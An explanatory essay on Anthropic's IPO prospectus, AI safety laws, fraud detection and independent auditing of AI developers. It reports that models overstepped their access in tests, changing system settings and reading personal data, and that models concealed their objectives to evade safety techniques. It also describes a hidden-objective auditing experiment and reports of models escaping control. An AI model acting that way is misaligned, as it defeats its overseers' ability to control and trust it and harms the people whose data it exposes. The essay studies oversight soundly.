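In its SEC filing, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run them with appropriate safeguards. This is the filing's best-known sentence, and it is more guarded than the headlines suggested. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full.

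Other passages are more informative because they describe things that have already happened. Anthropic told investors that:

- in one of the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, a model had changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information;
- its most capable models had shown abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons;
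- people had already got around its safeguards, which it called incomplete;
- its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's conclusion that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". This is a serious admission for a safety-focused company, because its future safety claims could rest on weaker evidence than today's.

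Anthropic said its success depended largely on developing the best frontier models. It acknowledged that their capabilities might therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic also warned about this use of AI, saying that because its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, misaligned behavior could undermine that work.

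A company also has to keep the document up to date until the sale. Anthropic filed an amendment on November 2, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares it with the first version. Anthropic now said it might "imminently" reach a point, defined in its voluntary safety policy, at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. If it had stayed private, it would have been freer to keep that internal forecast from the public.

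Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent. The amendment to the prospectus also gave buyers the less favorable margin under standard accounting, about −3 percent, from an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. Both margins can be accurate because adjusted figures leave out some costs. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to computing power rented at short notice and to $2.0 billion in charges for a program that matches donations.

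### Why long warnings say little about likelihood

Lawyers advise companies to disclose almost every risk, because a company can get into legal trouble for omitting a risk that later hurts investors but seldom does for including one that never hurts them. Courts may also dismiss a claim over a failed forecast if the company gave specific warnings with it. This judge-made rule can protect a company in an initial public offering, where the safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 does not apply.

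If nearly every company includes a warning, the warning is almost no evidence that a particular company has the problem. Suppose one AI company in ten has a serious privacy flaw, and every company with the flaw warns about leaks. If only 20 percent of the companies without the flaw include the same warning, a company that includes it has a 36 percent chance of having the flaw. If 95 percent of them include it, the chance is 10.5 percent, barely above the original 10 percent.

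The rules do not require companies to say how likely each risk is. If the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages, which doesn't need probabilities either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, but Anthropic's sentence about existential risk contains no number. Anthropic could lawfully have given a sincere estimate with a reasonable basis, but that would have given investors another statement to challenge.

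Investors accuse Alphabet of presenting existing problems as only possibilities. Anthropic largely avoided this. It wrote, for example, that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". But readers still can't tell how many breaches there were.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and that the shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, November 19. Buyers may still have believed the warning. A disaster that ended humanity would make every other investment worthless too, so they would have gained nothing by buying something else. For the same reason, a falling share price is a poor indicator of that kind of danger.

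### What critics said about the filing

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He points out that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Mills, by contrast, calls it "an unusually candid warning" and says no company in modern history had gone to such extremes.

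The filing is much more alarming than an ordinary prospectus but milder than what Amodei says in interviews. An investor would struggle to base a lawsuit on that difference, because Amodei's estimate was public and anyone could have compared it with the filing.

A more practical complaint is that the filing commits Anthropic to little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that experts think this leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting anyone.

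The details of board control support this complaint. According to the cover of the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must agree. The trust can therefore probably fill only three seats without the founders' consent. Anthropic disclosed the exception, so the cover is unlikely to count as a half-truth, but anyone who read only the cover would think the trust was stronger than it is.

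*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argues that investors should test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that power after a missed revenue target. A prospectus can't settle this, because it describes arrangements on a certain date without promising to keep them. When Amodei rang the opening bell at Nasdaq, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Section 11 does not cover that statement because he made it in a speech.

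The legal form does have some effect. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites a July 2026 Delaware court ruling that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while those of public benefit corporations must balance it with other interests. Anthropic's directors can therefore give up profit for safety with less fear of a lawsuit. In the prospectus, its founders say they held back their most capable model until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". But the form mostly permits directors to be careful rather than forcing them to be. Only shareholders can sue them for ignoring the public, and in a listed company those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

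Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts harm to the public only where it could become a cost to the company. He compared the prospectus with his register of 103 AI risks and found that the prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" that covers harm to everyone else.

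Anthropic can fairly be defended on the grounds that a prospectus exists to inform investors and the company did what the law asks, but that doesn't justify relying on the document. In the earlier example, a model had a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the developer expected to lose only $200 million if that happened. A prospectus could accurately describe this risk as a potential loss of $200 million.

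Delaware law already requires a report somewhat like Chakravorti's statement. A public benefit corporation must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has served its purpose and the people it affects. The company can largely choose its own measures, and Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

Some critics wanted regulators to block Anthropic's IPO. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) argued that savers would suffer when the company's bills came due, and noted that nobody had audited its 2026 results. By the time of the amendment, Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing power and other infrastructure totaled about $895 billion. But the rules allow unaudited figures for part of a year, and the SEC's job is to enforce disclosure, not to reject companies that disclose large risks.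 Others accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which the October filing left out. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare them and that they would probably appear in the next amendment. That amendment came five days later and included the results.

### How SpaceX described Grok

SpaceX filed a prospectus in June 2026, after absorbing xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Gadinis contrasts SpaceX's language with Anthropic's. SpaceX described Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as "intended to provide users with greater flexibility and control", while Anthropic emphasized restraint.

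Gadinis traces the difference to how the companies earn money. xAI relies heavily on advertising, so it benefits when people keep talking to a less constrained chatbot. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses such as banks and insurers, which want predictability. Each company described its approach to safety in terms that would appeal to its customers. Investors can't use the documents to rank the companies on safety, because neither passage shows how often the models do harm and securities law doesn't require the companies to run the same safety test.

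### What AI laws require

AI laws could fill some of these gaps because they don't depend on what matters to investors. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic endorsed it after opposing SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it in December 2025, follows California's law closely. The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models.

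The US laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers above both of California's thresholds | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
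| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarizes catastrophic-risk assessments | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
| What they must tell authorities | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request; for systemic-risk models, serious incidents without undue delay |
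| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and made in good faith | Punishable | Punishable if made to regulators who request information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed; duties begin January 1, 2027 | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

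California's ban on false statements is the closest thing in these laws to a rule against overstated safety claims. The state's attorney general does not have to show that an investor lost money or that anyone intended to deceive. A developer could break the law by sincerely but unreasonably telling the public that its model couldn't help build a biological weapon. The ban probably doesn't cover vague promotional claims.

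California also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. The law lists subjects the framework must address, such as how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. A developer that promises less therefore takes on less legal risk, a weakness securities law shares. If the developer makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

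In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's SB 53 and said that its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, would remain voluntary. The July 2026 version of that policy has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Breaking the policy does not in itself violate SB 53, but lying about whether Anthropic had followed it could.

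The public sees only part of what developers report. California's incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. Developers can redact their public reports to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

In the EU, frontier developers give most information about their safety tests to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for their models. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also agreed to publish summaries of their safety reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

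California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another kind is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests and injured nobody, so the law probably did not require the company to report them.

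杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, reports that on October 27 three Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to five companies, including Anthropic, requesting details of every known case in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards. They also asked to be told of new cases within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. The letter put political pressure on the companies but did not create a legal duty.

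The American penalties are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. An EU fine could matter much more. The limit depends on the previous year's revenue, but 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be nearly $1 billion. A public finding that a developer lied about catastrophic risk might cost the developer more than any American fine, especially if its customers chose it for being careful.

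### Which questions the law makes developers answer

The table covers a large developer that sells its models in California and the EU and has listed its shares in the United States. New York's law will add similar duties in January. A private developer would not have the duties to investors.

| A citizen's question | Duty that compels an answer | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety tests did the model fail? | SB 53, for catastrophic risks | A summary of results at release, not every test |
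| How likely is a catastrophe? | None requires a probability | Whatever executives choose to say |
| Has a model broken into anyone's computers? | Securities law if it matters to investors; SB 53 and EU rules if it is serious enough | Possibly a sentence in a filing; reports to authorities are mostly confidential |
| How dangerous are the models it uses only internally? | SB 53 | Little, because the summaries go to a state agency |
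| What was the model trained on? | EU rules | A summary |
| Did outsiders check the tests? | SB 53 | How far outside evaluators took part |
| Why did the company weaken its safety framework? | SB 53 | Its stated reasons, within 30 days |
| Did it follow its voluntary safety policy? | None directly, though false answers may be illegal | Whatever the company publishes |
| Who controls the company, and is it losing money? | Securities law | Detailed answers, with yearly accounts that an auditor has checked |
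| What has its AI cost people who never used it? | None | Whatever journalists, researchers and courts find out |

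## How false claims are caught and what independent checks add

Disclosure laws do little to stop lying unless somebody checks what companies disclose. In economists' models, a false claim is profitable when the gain from it is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose Larkfield would gain $6 million by falsely telling investors that Docket works with no human involvement. It has a one in three chance of getting caught and paying a $12 million penalty. The average penalty is $4 million, which is less than the gain, so Larkfield can expect to profit from the lie. Deterring the lie would require a penalty above $18 million or a chance of detection above one half.

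Bigger penalties do little to deter lies that outsiders seldom discover. For a lie about privacy leaks with a 2 percent chance of coming to light, the penalty would have to exceed $300 million. If Larkfield is worth only $40 million, it can't lose more than that, so no fine will deter the lie unless the chance of detection is above 15 percent. The $18 million judgment against Air AI was already more than the company could pay, and it had to pay only $50,000.

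Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. If regulators would punish Larkfield one time in ten even for a true claim, lying raises its risk of punishment only from 10 percent to 33 percent. The penalty would then have to exceed about $26 million to deter lying, up from $18 million. Unreliable safety tests could cause this problem, because a careful developer might fail them almost as often as a careless one.

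Managers' incentives may also differ from their company's. A chief executive who sells shares before a false claim is exposed may keep the money while the company pays the fine.

### How much fraud nobody catches

The chance of detecting fraud is hard to measure because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated it using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

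Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers also looked harder at those companies. The economists studied 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

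Suppose, for example, that fraud was found at 6 percent of the former Andersen clients and 2 percent of the other companies. If both groups were equally likely to commit fraud, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the Andersen clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches one fraud in three. The actual ratio depended on how the economists measured misconduct.

| Measure of misconduct | Share detected in normal times | Companies involved in an average year |
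|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 29% | 2.5% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 41% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 47% | 10% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 52% | 8% |

The method suits the first two measures best, because a new auditor is likely to notice false accounts but may never hear about a secret price-fixing deal. The economists' best estimate, which combines those two measures, is a detection rate of 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 45 percent). They used this rate for the whole right-hand column.

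The best-known estimate is that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. Between 1998 and 2005, an average of 3.4 percent of companies were committing a fraud that later led to a serious shareholder lawsuit, and dividing that by a detection rate of 33 percent gives 10 percent. However, the 33 percent rate is for accounting problems. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47 percent gives about 7 percent.

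"Fraud" also has a broad meaning here. The companies settled these lawsuits without a court deciding whether anyone had meant to deceive. Some cases concerned silence about other wrongdoing. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had not told investors that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with a rival. So the figure doesn't mean that one in ten large companies knowingly invented its results.

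The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures from before the scandal and found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. Between 2004 and 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. This second test is less reassuring for shareholder lawsuits, because the other companies' rate was still 63 percent of the Andersen clients' rate and there were only 53 cases.

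The method also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients. It probably didn't, in which case ordinary scrutiny catches even less than a third of frauds. But the true share could be more than a third if nervous new auditors treated borderline accounting as misconduct.

These data are more than 20 years old and cover only listed companies, so they can't provide a detection rate for AI developers. They do suggest that fraud is caught less often at smaller companies. The estimated detection rate for securities fraud was 29 percent at companies with less than $750 million in assets, compared with 47 percent at larger ones. Private start-ups publish much less information than either group.

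### Who exposes fraud

The same three economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, had earlier examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles on each. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) reports that the company itself revealed the problem in 30 percent of cases, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table breaks down the other 152 cases.

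| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Customers or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to police company accounts, exposed fewer than one in five of these frauds. Employees and industry regulators did better because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. Journalists mattered most in the biggest scandals, and their share rose to 24 percent when the economists weighted cases by the size of fines and settlements.

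The figure for short sellers is the least certain, because only 3.5 percent of cases clearly began with them. The economists credited them with other cases because bets against the company had been unusually high in the months before the news broke, but the short sellers may have heard rumors from someone else.

Exposing fraud often damaged people's careers. Among employees who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed it. The first group contained only 16 auditors, but the difference is large. Journalists were the exception and tended to get better jobs afterward.

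Paying people to report fraud seems to help expose it. The American False Claims Act gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. This matters most in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Employees exposed 41 percent of healthcare frauds, compared with 14 percent of those in other industries, and healthcare did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits. By contrast, the share of fraud cases exposed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave them more protection against dismissal. The period after the act was short, so this is only weak evidence that job protection is not enough.

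### What liars lose when they are caught

A company caught lying may lose the trust of customers, lenders and investors as well as being fined. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American companies that the SEC had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. They estimated that for each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Legal penalties accounted for only $0.36 of the extra loss, and damage to reputation for $2.71. Drawing on this research, Dyck and colleagues put the reputational loss at about 25 percent of a company's share value.

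This is the best evidence that markets punish companies that lie. If Larkfield inflated its value by $6 million and suffered the average loss, getting caught would cost it about $24.5 million. Lying would therefore lose money on average if the chance of detection were above about 25 percent, even if the fine were small. But the SEC tends to pursue serious cases, so an ordinary exaggeration probably costs less. The accused founders in the study of venture fraud also found investors for new companies about as easily as founders who had not been accused.

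Concern for reputation may do little to discourage false safety claims. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied companies that had broken environmental rules and found that their shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost them, which suggests little reputational damage. An AI developer's customers might react just as mildly to a false safety claim that mainly endangered other people.

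### Who could catch an AI developer

AI developers face scrutiny from most of the kinds of people and organizations that exposed the older frauds, but few of these have enough access to test a safety claim.

| Detector | What it can check best | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Capability and safety claims, using internal records | Fear for their careers, and confidentiality agreements |
| Journalists | Claims that staff or documents contradict | They need sources |
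| Short sellers | Claims that affect sales | They can't easily bet against private companies |
| Rivals | What released models can do | They can't see unreleased models or internal tests |
| Users | Failures in their own work | They rarely learn how common a failure is |
| Outside researchers | Released models and published test methods | Developers control their access |

Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, short sellers have been able to make money by proving that its models are worse than advertised. But they profit when the share price falls, so they have little reason to investigate a danger that wouldn't reduce Anthropic's earnings.

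Outside researchers have uncovered things that companies did not advertise, such as the 27 versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They can study a model freely if its weights are public. With a closed model, the developer can suspend the account of anyone who tests its safeguards without permission, and can change the model before others repeat the test.

Industry regulators exposed 13 percent of the older frauds, often while inspecting a company for another reason. Drug makers and airlines have to let inspectors in, but the United States has no equivalent inspector for frontier AI. This is the largest gap in how false claims about AI are caught, and it means the developer's own staff are the people most likely to notice a false safety claim.

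### How far the law protects staff who speak up

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms. OpenAI removed them from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from them. Nobody knows how many had kept quiet before they were released. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

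California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a serious danger or use contracts to prevent them from reporting it. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

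SB 53's whistleblower protection has gaps. An engineer who isn't responsible for those risks but comes across a hidden test result may have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 doesn't protect leaks to journalists, and a confidentiality agreement can still cover technical details they would need. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

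Under federal securities law, the SEC pays people 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects when their information leads to a case worth more than $1 million. It also prohibits companies from using contracts to stop people reporting to it. An employee who proves that a developer lied to investors about a model's abilities could therefore receive a large award. SB 53 offers no reward for proving that a developer lied to the public about a catastrophic risk, and the SEC may pay one only if the lie also misled investors. If healthcare is a fair guide, this difference will affect which lies are exposed.

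### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid its auditors

Auditors could look at internal records without risking their careers, but the company being checked usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much that matters in a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

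Gujarat required many factories to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. A strict auditor could expect to lose the client. The economists took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
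- a separate team measured pollution again at some factories soon after the audit;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

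The same auditing firms often worked under both systems at once, and were more truthful under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the old system's main problem was incentives rather than skill. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

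The trial introduced most of the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements. The audits worked because a regulator received the reports and could act on them. Honest reports to a factory's own managers might not have reduced pollution.

### Who checks the AI developers

AI developers already let some outsiders examine their models, and more checks are due by the end of 2026. The table compares these arrangements with Gujarat's reformed audits.

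| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed auditors | Chance | A central fund | The factory's pollution | Reports go to the regulator |
| British and American testing institutes | Governments | Taxpayers | Closed models, if the developer agrees | What the government and its agreements allow |
| EU AI Office | EU law | Mainly taxpayers | Documents and models it demands | Findings, minus trade secrets |
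| Evaluators working inside companies | The developer | Usually the developer | What the contract allows | What the contract allows |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | Enough to judge its safety controls, though no minimum is known | Reports go to the board; no known duty to publish |

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that don't depend on developers for money, so they come closest to Gujarat's central fund for paying auditors. But they often depend on developers for access. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the findings can cooperate less next time. The institutes need no permission to test models with public weights, and in September 2025 the American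 one published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Governments can also keep information from the public. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the leading AI companies met US officials at the White House in August 2026 to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private. Outsiders who don't know the standard can't easily interpret a company's claim that the government tested its model. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine developers that refuse to give it documents or access to a model.

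The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic bringing in outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and notes that the developers pay for this work. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight.

People inside a company have a major advantage in checking its models because they can have access that outsiders lack. In an experiment at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Four teams are too few to measure the benefit of access precisely, but the result suggests that even skilled outside checkers can miss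 a serious problem.

Evaluators who get more access to a company's information can have less freedom to publish. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, the evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text because METR had received sensitive information. Disclosing this condition is much better than hiding it, but readers still can't tell what a company would have refused to approve.

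Even a friendly outside check can uncover something. Anthropic came across the fourth break-in by its models only while preparing files for METR.

Six companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence safety on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditors' reports, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

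*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that the companies later accepted. By December 31, each must hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee meet. The companies have no deadline for finishing an audit.

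Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the standards have to exist. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company didn't write. But under the accord, each developer sets its own internal standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which would help if the standards were demanding.

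Some auditors want stricter rules for their own industry. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both articles come from people whose firms could profit from such rules. Their argument is still sound, because buyers who can't distinguish a thorough audit from a superficial one will choose the cheaper one, which is the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market.

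### Could Gujarat's changes work for AI?

The accord's signatories could copy the first two changes fairly easily. They could pay into a common fund, and a government agency or independent board could assign each of them an auditor. An auditor who wrote a harsh report would then have less reason to fear losing the work.

The industry may be moving partly toward independent checks. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea follows a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. No single developer could dismiss such a tester, but the largest ones together might still control its budget and rules.

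Rechecking audits would change auditors' incentives further. Suppose an AI auditor expects to earn $4 million in future profit from a client, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 35 percentage points, as in the older fraud cases. Reporting a problem then costs the auditor $1.4 million on average. If an independent team repeats one audit in five, and an auditor caught hiding a problem loses its license and $10 million of other business, hiding the problem costs $2 million on average. The auditor is then better off reporting it, provided that the second team would find it.

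That condition is much harder to meet in AI than in Gujarat. There, a second team could hold a probe in the same chimney and get a similar reading, but two competent teams can reach different conclusions about a model's safety even if both are honest. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. A developer may also replace a model before anyone can repeat the audit.

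One way around this is to test the auditors on models with known flaws, as Anthropic did with its four teams. A regulator could plant a flaw in a model, keep it secret and publish how often each auditor found it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. An evaluator's record of finding planted flaws would be better evidence of whether to trust it than its social connections.

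Auditors can stick to questions about a developer's work that have definite answers, such as whether it ran the tests it described, whether it reported all the results, whether an unsafe result delayed a release, and how many records it searched for incidents. Two teams with the same records should agree on the answers. No auditor can yet reliably estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so a clean audit is good evidence that a developer is honest but much weaker evidence that its model is safe.
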